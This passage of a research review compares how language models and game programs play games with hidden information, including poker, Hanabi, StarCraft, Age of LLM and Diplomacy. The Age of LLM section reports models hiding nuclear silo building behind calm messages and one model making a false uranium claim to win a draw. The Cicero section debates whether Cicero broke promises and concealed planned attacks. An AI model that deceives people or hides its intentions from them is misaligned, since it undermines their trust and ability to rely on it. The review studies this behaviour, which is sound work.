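Over a longer match, Astra might have noticed that Llama never folded the queen, and might then have stopped bluffing. The test therefore shows that reasoning about an unfamiliar opponent didn't help in a single deal, but leaves open whether models can learn an opponent's habits over many deals and exploit them.

### Why the same models lose at poker

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke even in the solved games but lost 17.8 and 30.8 big blinds per 100 hands in Provost and colleagues' poker test, even though GPT-5.4 had a higher thinking setting there. The different units don't explain this contrast. GPT-5.4's poker loss was about 12% of the forced bets in each hand. In a game with 6 chips of antes, that share would be 0.7 chips per deal, close to what the weakest models lost to the equilibrium.

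Size is the most obvious explanation. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets and Leduc Hold'em has 936, according to *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), while no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. In the eight-card game described earlier, an opponent can hold only ten hands at the start, and a model can list them all in its written reasoning. A hold'em opponent can hold 1,225, and their relative strength changes as new cards appear. Most frontier models already made more serious mistakes in the harder solved games, so a larger drop in full poker is to be expected.

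Keeping track of the game is also easier in GENSTRAT. Before every decision, the software lists the model's hand, the pot, each player's chips and any special roles, whereas Hold'em players have to recognise straights and flushes among as many as seven cards. But misread cards can explain only part of the poker losses. GPT-5.3 misread about two hands in every 100 and lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, so misreadings would explain the whole loss only if each one cost 8 big blinds. Confusing a suited hand with an unsuited one usually costs far less.

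The age of the models matters when comparing these results with older ones. Earlier models did not always play well even in small games. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o4-mini lost to a near-equilibrium program in Leduc Hold'em. Age can't explain why GPT-5.4 does well in one test and badly in the other, but the gap may be smaller for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which the poker tests left out.

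## Hanabi, where cards are hidden but nobody is an opponent

In the card game Hanabi, two to five players share one score, so any trouble they have with hidden cards can't come from an opponent. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, compares the game's hidden information to poker's. In the largest test so far, reasoning models scored about twice as many points as non-reasoning models, but far fewer than programs built for the game.

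### Rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team builds one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. Players hold four or five cards facing outwards and see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a clue, which points out every card of one colour, or every card of one number, in a teammate's hand. This uses one of the team's eight clue tokens.
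- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it doesn't fit on a pile, the team loses one of its three lives.

The game ends when the team runs out of lives or completes every pile, or one round after the deck runs out.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a turn that shows the kind of deduction involved. A model has just learned from a clue that its last card is green, and the green pile has reached 2. The discard pile contains two green 1s, one green 3 and both green 4s, and the model can see the other green 2 and the green 5 in teammates' hands. The model worked out that its card must be the remaining green 3, which is safe to play.

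A clue also carries information because a teammate chose to give it. Suppose a player's yellow card must be a 2 or a 4, and the yellow pile has reached 3. If a teammate gives a clue about that card, it is probably the 4, because a 2 would be useless. As in poker, this inference depends on an assumption about how someone else behaves. But Hanabi clues must be true, and the teammate wants the player to understand them. Being predictable helps the team, so the best strategy never needs to randomise. Hanabi players therefore can't be exploited for making a move too often or too rarely, as poker players can, but they still have to track hidden cards and interpret their partners' moves.

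### Seventeen language models

Ramesh and colleagues presented their study at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They tested 17 models at tables of two to five players, with a separate copy of the same model in every seat. Each model played ten shuffles at each table size, or 40 games per set-up. The prompt listed the legal moves, so illegal moves, which are a problem in some war games with fog of war, could rarely decide a game.

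The three set-ups take their names from the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- In Watson, the minimal version, the model sees the piles, the discards, its teammates' cards and what each player has learned directly from clues.
- In Sherlock, the game engine adds a list of what each card could still be. If a clue points out only a player's second card as red, for example, the list for the first card no longer includes red. The prompt also gives strategy advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities.
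- In Mycroft, the model gets the strategy advice but has to keep the lists itself. On each turn it receives its previous notes and the moves made since, then writes new notes on everyone's cards. A game can last more than 60 turns.

With the minimal prompt, the eight reasoning models averaged about 13.5 points and the nine non-reasoning models about 6.5. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with about 15. The best non-reasoning model, GPT-4.1, scored about 10.5, and only one reasoning model scored lower.

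These averages compare different models, but two from DeepSeek are a closer match. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored about 14, while DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with the same number of parameters (671 billion), scored about 5. Both R1's training and its thinking during the game may contribute to that difference. Ramesh and colleagues set reasoning effort to high for every model with that setting, so their results don't show how scores change with the thinking budget.

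Some errors, like the misread cards in poker, had little to do with hidden information. One model played a green 5 on a pile that had only reached 2, and its stated reason was that this would add three points. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3 usually lost all their lives within about 25 turns, while most models lasted more than 60.

The engine's help in Sherlock widened the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9 points, though o4-mini gained only 0.6. The best reasoning models averaged 15 to 17 points, about the level of the weakest quarter of 80,699 human games from BoardGameGeek. Every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3 scored lower than with the minimal prompt. Grok 3 lost 3.9 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1.

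Non-reasoning models could generally follow a simple rule such as always playing the safe move, but instructions to calculate probabilities often confused them. The answer format may have made this worse. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 would have done better if it had reasoned about the moves before rating them.

All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

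### The cost of tracking beliefs

Ramesh and colleagues tested Mycroft only on the strongest reasoning models. The table shows average scores rounded to whole points and the drop from Sherlock to Mycroft rounded to one decimal place.

| Model | Minimal prompt (Watson) | Engine's lists (Sherlock) | Own notes (Mycroft) | Drop without the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 1.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 14 | 17 | 15 | 2.1 |
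| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 16 | 12 | 3.7 |
| o4-mini | 15 | 15 | 11 | 3.7 |

Sherlock and Mycroft both include strategy advice, but the engine keeps the lists in Sherlock, while the models keep their own notes in Mycroft. The drop between them is therefore the best available measure of how much belief tracking lowers scores. It averages 2.7 points. In Mycroft, the four models fell an average of 11.4 points short of a perfect score, so tracking accounts for about a quarter of the shortfall. The share ranges from about an eighth for o3 to nearly 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

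A quarter could be too low, because the engine's lists reflect only the clues, so even in Sherlock a model has to count the discards and its teammates' cards to narrow the possibilities further. It could also be too high, because in Mycroft a model has to write notes on as many as 20 cards every turn, and a mistake can carry over into later turns. A better way of keeping notes might cause a smaller drop. With only 40 games per set-up, o3's small drop could also be partly luck.

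The minimal prompt is a poor test of belief tracking, even though it provides the least help overall. The engine still reports what every teammate has learned from clues, so the model doesn't have to remember it. That may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better with the minimal prompt than with their own notes.

The researchers checked the notes by having o4-mini compare them with the engine's record in five-player games. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok 3 Mini's deductions scored 0.57 for accuracy and o4-mini's scored 0.33. Grok 3 Mini also lost fewer points without the engine, as one would expect if bad notes caused the losses. But the comparison covers only two models, and o4-mini graded its own notes.

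Correct beliefs don't help much if a model fails to use them. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) reports more than 3,000 Hanabi trials in which some models received a map of who believed what. Putting the map in the prompt as text made little difference to strong models. When software used the map to shortlist moves, strong models succeeded in 100% of the trials that depended on what one player thinks another believes, compared with 20% without it. But the shortlist replaces some of the model's own reasoning, so better use of beliefs doesn't explain all of the improvement.

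Training can raise a model's scores, but the model may still play worse when it has to track the game itself. Ramesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small non-reasoning model, on move ratings from o3's games. Its score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 with the engine's lists and from 1.7 to 8.3 with its own notes. After training, it still scored 4 points lower with its own notes than with the engine's lists.

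In the closest thing to a test of extra thinking, a model produced five answers per turn and chose among them. This added about 1.5 points with the minimal prompt but only 0.1 with the Sherlock prompt, because the five answers usually recommended the same move. But repeated sampling is a limited form of reasoning, and a longer chain of thought might find a move that none of the five answers recommended.

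### Search in earlier Hanabi programs

Purpose-built programs were already close to a perfect score before language models could play Hanabi competently. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, added search to several of them with a method called SPARTA. All players first agree on a blueprint. In the simplest version, only one player departs from it:

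1. The searching player lists every hand it could be holding, given the cards it sees and the clues so far.
2. When a teammate moves, the searcher crosses out any hand that would have led the teammate to make a different move under the blueprint.
3. On its own turn, the searcher tries each legal move in many simulated games, drawing its hidden hand from the list. In these simulations, everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. It then plays the move with the best average score.

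Taking beliefs from a blueprint in this way is unsafe in poker, but in Hanabi the beliefs are correct, because the teammates really do follow the blueprint. Lerer and colleagues proved that search can lower the expected score by at most

2TΔ|A|/√N,

where T is the maximum length of the game, Δ is the range of possible rewards, |A| is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations per move. Four times as many simulations halve this possible loss. The same kind of search that can backfire against an opponent is therefore safe with a cooperative partner whose strategy is known.

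The table gives average scores for two players. SmartBot is a hand-written program, and SAD learned by playing with copies of itself.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| SAD | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

When one player searched, SmartBot recovered about 60% of the points it had been missing, and SAD recovered about half. The true shares are somewhat higher because some shuffles make a perfect score of 25 impossible. Search also helped in games with more players, raising SAD's five-player score from 23.01 to 23.91.

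Search is much harder when both players do it. If each searches independently while assuming that the other follows the blueprint, both misread their partner's moves, and Lerer and colleagues found that such teams play poorly. To solve this, they had each player replay the other's search exactly, including its random numbers, for every set of cards the other might be seeing. At the largest setting they tested, this took about 1,200 times as many simulated games as a single searcher and raised SmartBot's score by only 0.27 points.

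Later work added little to the scores in the standard game. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) introduced a search method that beat SPARTA, but the gain was much larger in a harder variant with fewer clues, probably because the standard blueprints were already strong. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists best scores of 24.62 for two players and between 24.83 and 24.96 for three to five players.

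These programs outscore the language models by at least 7 points, but search explains only a small part of that, because the blueprints score 23 or 24 without it. Their main advantage is a detailed agreement about what each move means. The program that holds the records for three to five players uses its clues as a numerical code to instruct several teammates at once. The language models had no such agreement, so they had to guess how their teammates would interpret a clue. Strong play doesn't require written reasoning, either. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports scores of up to 23 for BERT and DistilBERT, two small language models that choose moves without writing out their reasoning.

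### Unfamiliar partners

Purpose-built programs often do much worse with unfamiliar teammates, who don't know their private codes. Language models seem to adapt better. Using the Mycroft set-up, Ramesh and colleagues put one copy of Grok 3 Mini on teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. The mixed teams scored about 1.7 points more than all-o4-mini teams, which is nearly half the difference between all-o4-mini and all-Grok teams. They tested only this pairing.

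Search programs can also stay closer to what a human partner would expect. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) started from a strategy that imitated human players and penalised moves that strayed far from it. The program scored much higher with copies of itself than the imitation strategy did, and it predicted human moves at least as well.

But all these partners want the same result. A Hanabi player can assume that a clue is true and meant to help, while a poker player who trusted every bet would fold to every bluff. A model could therefore excel at Hanabi without learning to doubt what others tell it or to conceal what it knows. These studies also don't include games with every card face up, which would show how much larger the advantage of reasoning models is when nothing is hidden.

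## StarCraft and other war games under fog

In StarCraft II, the opponent keeps building and moving while a player thinks, whereas a Hanabi team can take as long as it likes over a clue. A poor result in StarCraft II could therefore come from time pressure as easily as from the hidden information or the opponent. The best evidence on time pressure comes from STAR, a smaller war game that language models have played both in turns and in real time. Models that think at length did much better than their faster versions in the turn-based game, but worse in real time.

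### What StarCraft adds

Each StarCraft player collects minerals and gas, builds a base, raises an army and tries to destroy the other player's base. Fog of war hides every part of the map that the player's own units and buildings can't currently see.

Poker players learn about each other's cards just by watching the bets, but StarCraft players have to send a unit to scout. The scout may die, and what it saw starts to go out of date as soon as it leaves. The player therefore has to estimate what the enemy has probably done since the last sighting. For example, a player who saw no tank factory four minutes into the game has to guess whether there is one at minute six.

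The game also has no turns and requires a huge number of small actions. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a professional match lasts 20 to 30 minutes, with hundreds of actions per minute. A language model that needs 19 seconds per reply could give only about 80 replies in a 25-minute match. Researchers usually deal with this by pausing the game while the model generates a reply, having scripts carry out most of the actions, or both.

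### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top StarCraft league, in 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, describe it as an end-to-end neural network that learned from a huge number of human games and then from matches within a league of AI players. "End-to-end" means the network turned observations directly into actions. AlphaStar therefore did not search during a game as Libratus did during a poker hand, and its heavy computation went into training. It showed that a program can play very well under fog and time pressure without search or written reasoning, but it provides no evidence about what extra thinking would add.

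### Scripts, memories and checks

The first language models to play full games of StarCraft had a lot of help from software. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextStarCraft II, which describes the game in text and accepts broad commands such as training a unit or attacking. Scripts choose where each building goes and what each soldier shoots at. The models played against the game's built-in AI at level 5 of 10, a modest opponent roughly equal to a player in the middle of Silver, the second-lowest league. GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games, GPT-3.5 Turbo won 11, Gemini Pro won 5 and Claude 2.1 won 3.

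That estimate comes from Wu and Hu (2026), *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, a paper published at a 2025 workshop. They used the same interface and tested old models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Their system, EpicStar, stores 4,592 moments from five games that a rule-based bot won. During play, it finds the stored moment most similar to the current one and repeats the bot's action. It also occasionally prompts the language model for ideas, which it uses when it finds nothing usable in memory.

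With GPT-4o-mini, EpicStar won 67.5% of 40 games at level 5, and 60% with the model's ideas switched off. At level 6, it won 30% with the ideas and 17.5% without them. The ideas therefore added three wins in 40 games at level 5 and five at level 6, which could be luck. Most of the wins at level 5 came from copying the bot.

Shen and colleagues removed the scripts in their test, SC2Arena, so the model has to name the units, the action and the target itself. Their system splits this work between a planner, which writes a command such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor, which turns it into game instructions. Verifiers check the output of both and send back mistakes for correction.

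With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the full system won 55% of 60 games against the built-in AI at its "VeryHard" setting. It won 40% without the planner, 37% without the verifiers, and one game in 60 without either. The extra steps clearly helped, but besides giving the model time to think, the verifiers check the planner's commands against expert rules and the executor's instructions for errors. Without the verifiers, the share of valid actions fell from 48% to 19%.

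*LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also gave models the full range of StarCraft actions and a game encyclopedia to consult. The models could win complex scenarios but often made wrong decisions. Without task-specific instructions, they also invented facts and cooperated badly.

Win rates from different StarCraft papers aren't directly comparable, partly because researchers label the difficulty levels differently. Shen and colleagues call level 6 "Harder", while Wu and Hu call it "Very Hard".

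### Beyond All Reason

The same model can look very weak or strong depending on its scaffold. *RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Beyond All Reason, a war game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft. The game engine finds paths and picks targets, and the game pauses while the model thinks. The researchers ran Gemini 3.7 Flash with their own scaffold, RTSGameAgent, and three they adapted from StarCraft. One of these was *SwarmBrain* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model sets the strategy and fixed rules handle quick reactions.

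The table shows the share of 30 one-on-one games that Gemini won against the built-in AI at three levels.

| Scaffold | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From TextStarCraft II | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| From LLM-PySC2 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| From SwarmBrain | 80% | 23% | 13% |
| RTSGameAgent | 100% | 43% | 30% |

Changing the model mattered about as much. With RTSGameAgent at level 1, GPT-5.6 Luna won 20% of its games, GPT-5.6 Terra won 57% and Grok 4.6 won 73%. RTSGameAgent helps by letting the model command groups of units and plan several orders ahead, with conditions for moving from one order to the next. When Kim and colleagues removed the group commands and the planning built on them, Gemini's win rate at level 2 fell from 43% to 7%.

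People using the same interface won every one-on-one game at all three levels. The gap was even wider in four-player free-for-all games. The best model won 20% of these at level 1, where people won 100%, and none at level 3, where people won 70%.

Fog doesn't seem to be the main reason the models struggle. Kim and colleagues also built five short scenarios, some with fog and some without. In one, the player has to scout and destroy a fortified base hidden by fog. The eight models won 80% to 100% of these games at level 1. Another scenario has no fog, and the player knows in advance which units each enemy wave will contain. Most models won less than 30% of those games at level 1, and one won none. The scenarios differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of fog, but planning a defence was evidently hard even without it.

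The main experiments vary the model, the scaffold and the opponent, but not the thinking budget.

### Looking five seconds ahead

None of the StarCraft win rates so far compares one model at two thinking budgets. Shen and colleagues, for example, ran Qwen3-8B only with its thinking mode switched off. Zhang and colleagues came closer by giving the same model extra steps before it acted. They used Qwen3-8B against the built-in AI at "VeryHard", with 20 games for each version:

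- When the model acted on its first answer, it won no games.
- When it reviewed its answer before acting, it won one.
- When it also predicted how the game would look five seconds later, it won two.
- When StarWM, a copy of the model trained on about 50,000 examples from StarCraft, made the prediction, it won four.

One or two wins in 20 could be luck. The results for the larger Qwen3-32B are firmer evidence: StarWM and the review step raised its total from 13 wins to 28 in 60 games across three difficulty levels. But StarWM also adds knowledge of the game, so the improvement can't all be due to extra thinking.

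The extra steps helped most with running the economy. Qwen3-8B was unable to build units for lack of supplies 59% of the time, and reviewing its answer was enough to cut that to 9%. In one case, StarWM predicted that a new supply building would leave the player short of minerals, and the model trained a worker instead.

However, StarWM's predictions worked mainly for the part of the game that the player could already see. Zhang and colleagues compared them with the simple assumption that nothing would change in five seconds. StarWM's error was less than half as large for the player's own forces (3.46 compared with 8.37 on the paper's scale), but slightly larger for enemy forces (18.09 compared with 16.13). Adding earlier observations helped only a little.

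These results also depend on pausing the game. Qwen3-8B took about 2 seconds per decision on its own and nearly 12 with StarWM. In a live game, the forecast of the next five seconds would be out of date before Qwen3-8B could act.

### One war game at two speeds

STAR avoids this problem by testing models on turn-based and real-time versions of the same war game. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the game on a map of 15 by 15 hexagons, where two models command identical armies and try to destroy each other. Forests and hills protect the units on them, and fog hides enemy units that are out of sight. A model can think for as long as it likes in the turn-based version, but in the real-time version the battle continues while it thinks.

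The table shows the share of matches that selected models won.

| Model | In turns | In real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 8% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 81% | 62% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |

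The turn-based version had 14 models and the real-time version had 18, with different entrants, so a model's win rates in the two aren't directly comparable. Models can still be compared within each version. The thinking model beat its non-thinking counterpart's win rate in all three turn-based pairs, but had the lower win rate in both pairs that played in real time. DeepSeek's real-time results fit this pattern, with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, winning 52% of its matches and DeepSeek-Chat winning 62%.

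Qwen3-30B's action counts suggest why. The Instruct version took 492 actions per game and the Thinking version took 95. The Thinking version's commands had a lower error rate, 19% compared with 31%, but that didn't make up for acting a fifth as often.

GLM-4.6 came first in the real-time ranking with 178 actions per game, far fewer than Qwen3-30B-Instruct in second place, so the number of actions alone doesn't explain the ranking. Li and colleagues credit GLM-4.6's success partly to the fast servers it ran on. A model's real-time rank could therefore change if its provider changed servers.

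The turn-based results are the clearest sign in any of these war games that thinking helps under fog, but they have several weaknesses. The two Kimi models differed in training as well as thinking, and so did the two versions of Qwen3-30B. Only the Qwen3-8B pair compares one model with thinking on and off, and it has the smallest difference in win rate, 22 percentage points. Thinking also isn't essential for good play. DeepSeek-Chat, which normally answers fast, came third in turn-based play. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a test using simple video games, timed it at 1.8 seconds per move, compared with 166 for DeepSeek's reasoning model.

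The number of matches may also be very small. Li and colleagues had every model play every other but don't report how many matches each pair played. Qwen3-8B's win rate without thinking was 7.7%, which matches one win in 13. Each model had 13 opponents, so some pairs may have met only once. Even with so few matches, the gap between Kimi's perfect record and 14% is hard to explain by luck, but luck could explain the Qwen3-8B result.

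STAR also has no version without fog to compare these gains with.

### The cost of thinking against a clock

The same reversal happens without a rival player. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six kinds of arcade game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol at medium effort took about 19 seconds per reply, and Jev, a model built for quick decisions, took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six when the games paused during each reply, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. In one example, Mario runs into an enemy while the model is still deciding whether to jump.

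A slow model can lose its advantage through delay alone, so a reasoning model's loss in a real-time war game is weak evidence of how well it handles hidden information. Speed isn't enough to ensure a high score, though, since all ten quick decision models answered in under a second and their scores ranged from 1.7 to 16.6.

A model that is too slow to help during a game can still help by reasoning between games. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures, test corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, although it played without help during the games.

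Another approach is to think and act at the same time. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), a fast process chooses the moves and can read the unfinished reasoning of a slower one. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) instead trains a small model to decide when to stop thinking. The model held up as time pressure increased, while the alternatives got worse. However, the experiment measured time in tokens written by the model, not by a real clock, and used only simple two-dimensional games.

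### Errors and threats in Age of LLM

*Age of LLM* is a turn-based war game on a grid of 13 by 7 squares, so models have to deal with fog and an opponent but not a clock. They may take up to three actions per turn and can send each other messages. They win by destroying the enemy base with tanks or a nuclear bomb, or by getting the opponent to surrender. A bomb normally takes 25 units of uranium, and it also requires a finished silo and a scout that has found the enemy base. Neither player can see how much uranium the other has.

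Fifteen models played 54 matches, of which 46 ended with a bomb. The models attempted 5,258 actions, and 295 were illegal. About 58% of the illegal actions came from errors about the fog or the state of the game. In 101 cases, the model acted on a square it couldn't see. In 55, it gave orders to a unit that didn't exist or belonged to someone else, and in 14, it attacked a square with no valid target.

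*Age of LLM* treats the rate of illegal actions as a measure of how well a model tracks its beliefs, but the rate may be less informative than that. A model can target a hidden square because it forgot the rule, even if its belief about the enemy is correct. It can also make a legal move based on a false belief, which the rate doesn't capture. Fog and state errors made up only about 3% of all actions, and the link between illegal actions and losing could be due to chance.

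The matches can't show whether thinking helps, because every model ran at its highest available effort. Models that took longer didn't reliably win more. GPT-5.5 spent nearly five minutes per turn and won all seven of its matches, while Gemini Flash 3.5 spent 50 seconds and won eight of ten. These times also include delays at the companies that ran the models.

The paper warns against trusting its own ranking. Each model played only 3 to 15 matches, against different opponents, and pairs rarely replayed a match with sides swapped. Even GPT-5.5's perfect record is compatible with a true win rate of 59%. The rules changed during the study, and the prompt included two tactical tips that may have encouraged scouting and tank building. The paper recommends at least 20 matches per pair, with sides swapped.

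The models' threats are also hard to interpret. Near the end of the game, 28% of the eventual losers' messages contained a threat or a boast, which the paper counts as bluffing. It identifies these messages by keywords such as "crush", "launch" and "you will", without checking whether the sender could carry out the threat. Winners used such language almost as often, in 27% of their messages. Because bomb launches are secret, many losers also had no way of knowing they were about to lose, so some of their threats may have been sincere.

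The evidence that models hide their plans is somewhat better. When they built a silo, they mentioned anything nuclear only 14% of the time, whereas they announced new tanks 41% of the time. In 36% of silo builds, they sent a calm message such as "peaceful development continues". Nobody had told them to keep silos secret, but messages were optional, so a model that didn't mention its silo may not have thought to.

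In one match, DeepSeek V4 Pro offered GLM 5.2 a draw, backed by a threat: "I have 25 uranium now and my silo is operational". The silo was real, but DeepSeek had 24 units of uranium, one short of a bomb. It may have lied, miscounted or included the next turn's production. GLM 5.2, which had only 11 units, accepted and called DeepSeek's position "credible". No model accepted any of the other 13 peace offers.

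## Diplomacy, where intentions are hidden

Players in the board game Diplomacy can see every army and fleet, but not what the others intend to do or have told each other in private. Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022, predicts everyone's moves and uses those predictions to plan its own. It scored about twice as much as the people it played. General language models can now play the full game too. Reasoning models have not clearly beaten other strong models at it, but the main test compares different models and doesn't vary how long each one reasons.

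### An open board and private talks

In Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe in 1901, with no dice or cards. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). A player who holds 18 centres wins outright, though most games end in a draw or at a time limit.

Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's, and a fleet can carry an army across water. Every unit has a strength of one, and each supporting unit adds one, so an army can't push another out of a region alone but can with the support of a third. Players need each other's help to make progress, but the rules don't require them to keep their deals.

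A player's information set contains a single board but many possible conversations and plans. To judge which plans are likely, a program has to predict how people behave, which it can't learn just by playing against itself. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier program that learned this way. It was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people, because it had not learned what human allies expect.

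A player in Diplomacy may break a promise because they never meant to keep it, because they changed their mind, or because they tried to keep it and gave the wrong order. The first is a planned lie, but all three can look the same on the board, so telling them apart requires a record of what the player intended when sending the message.

### How Cicero chooses moves and messages

Cicero's builders had records of 40,408 human games with conversation, containing almost 13 million messages. During a game, the program works in four steps:

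1. It predicts each player's orders from the board and from that player's conversation with Cicero, using a model trained on the human games.
2. It adjusts the predictions with a planning method called piKL, which assumes that players want good results but mostly behave as people usually do. It then picks good orders for itself against the adjusted predictions.
3. It writes a message with a small language model. The model receives the orders Cicero currently plans for itself and the orders Cicero would like from the recipient. To choose the latter, Cicero takes the move that helps it most among those the recipient might plausibly make.
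4. It filters the message. The filters look for nonsense, for contradictions of the plan and for anything that would hurt Cicero, such as revealing an attack to its victim. In tournament games, the nonsense filters alone rejected 53% of messages.

Cicero plans again every time it sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, it plays its latest plan.

The planning method gives each possible order a a probability proportional to

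τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is how often people would give that order in the same situation, Q(a) is how much the order is worth to the player, and λ sets how closely players stick to human habits. Suppose people in an ally's position keep their word 90% of the time, and breaking it would be worth 0.1 more to the ally. With λ at 0.1, the chance of betrayal comes out at 23%. With λ at 0.03, it is 76%. Cicero repeats this calculation many times, because the value of one player's orders depends on everyone else's.

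Cicero therefore estimates what the sender of a message will probably do, given the message and what the sender would gain by doing something else, without ever deciding whether the message is a lie. In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will retreat, and pulls back. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its defences. If England agrees but asks France to leave two regions undefended, Cicero withdraws its fleet and keeps its armies where they are.

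### What planning and talking contributed

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, with five minutes for each round of talks. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The opponents didn't know they were facing a program.

The league result can't show how much of this came from planning, but Bakhtin and colleagues tested what the plan added to the messages. Two expert players rated messages for 126 situations without knowing which version of the program had written them. When the language model was given only the conversation, 76% of its messages fitted Cicero's plan, compared with 93% when it was also given the board and the planned orders. The share of high-quality messages rose from 21% to 37%.

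Better messages did not necessarily win more games. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries, with three copies able to talk and four silent. Copies that sent meaningful messages about moves gained only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 more centres. But copies of Cicero may be poor subjects for testing the effect of messages, since they adopted only 7% of each other's suggestions.

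The researchers also ran 24 games between Cicero and people who knew a program was playing. Cicero won 20, clearly more than the 14 or so expected if all players were equally skilled, since it filled 99 of the 168 seats. To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people before talks began what orders they planned, then checked whether they switched to a suggested move. People took up 21% of suggestions from other people and 11% from Cicero. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it "knows what moves to make".

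In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from human games with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations were weak, at 0.24 or less, and players in strong positions may have had more to discuss. None of the eight tactics is lying, so the study can't show whether lying helps players win.

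Cicero's strength thus lies mainly in choosing moves, using both planning during the game and values learned in training. These experiments are good evidence that a program can plan successfully when intentions are hidden. But they vary what Cicero can say rather than how long it plans, so they don't measure what extra planning time would add.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their evidence is mostly Cicero's design, which bases each message on the orders Cicero plans to give that turn. Cicero learned to connect messages with orders from another model, which the researchers trained on human games after removing the 5% of turns that looked most deceitful.

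Peter Park and colleagues disagreed in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In a passage that the scientific publisher PeerJ quotes on its site, they accuse Cicero of "premeditated deception", breaking deals and telling "outright falsehoods".

Cicero can make a promise to one player, receive a better offer from another and change its plan without telling the first. When it chooses its final orders, it gives very little weight to keeping them consistent with what it has said. Its promises about later turns are even less reliable, because it plans only the current turn and fills in the rest by imitating human players. A filter also blocks messages that would reveal an attack, so Cicero may say nothing to a player it is about to betray.

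Premeditated deception is harder to reconcile with Cicero's design. Cicero did not model how a message might affect a relationship over several turns, so it could not plan to win a player's trust and exploit it later. A false statement about its current orders would normally be an error, and such errors did happen. In a test on about 1,000 messages, the filter for contradictions caught only 65% of them.

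Wongkamjan and colleagues compared how often Cicero and people broke promises, using a program that extracted promised moves from messages and checked them against the final orders. By this count, Cicero broke a promise in 0.8% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. The comparison is rough because about half of the cases the program flagged were false alarms. The program also counted unannounced changes of plan as deception.

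The human players nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But their suspicions were very poor evidence of lying. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, the senders had labelled only five as lies.

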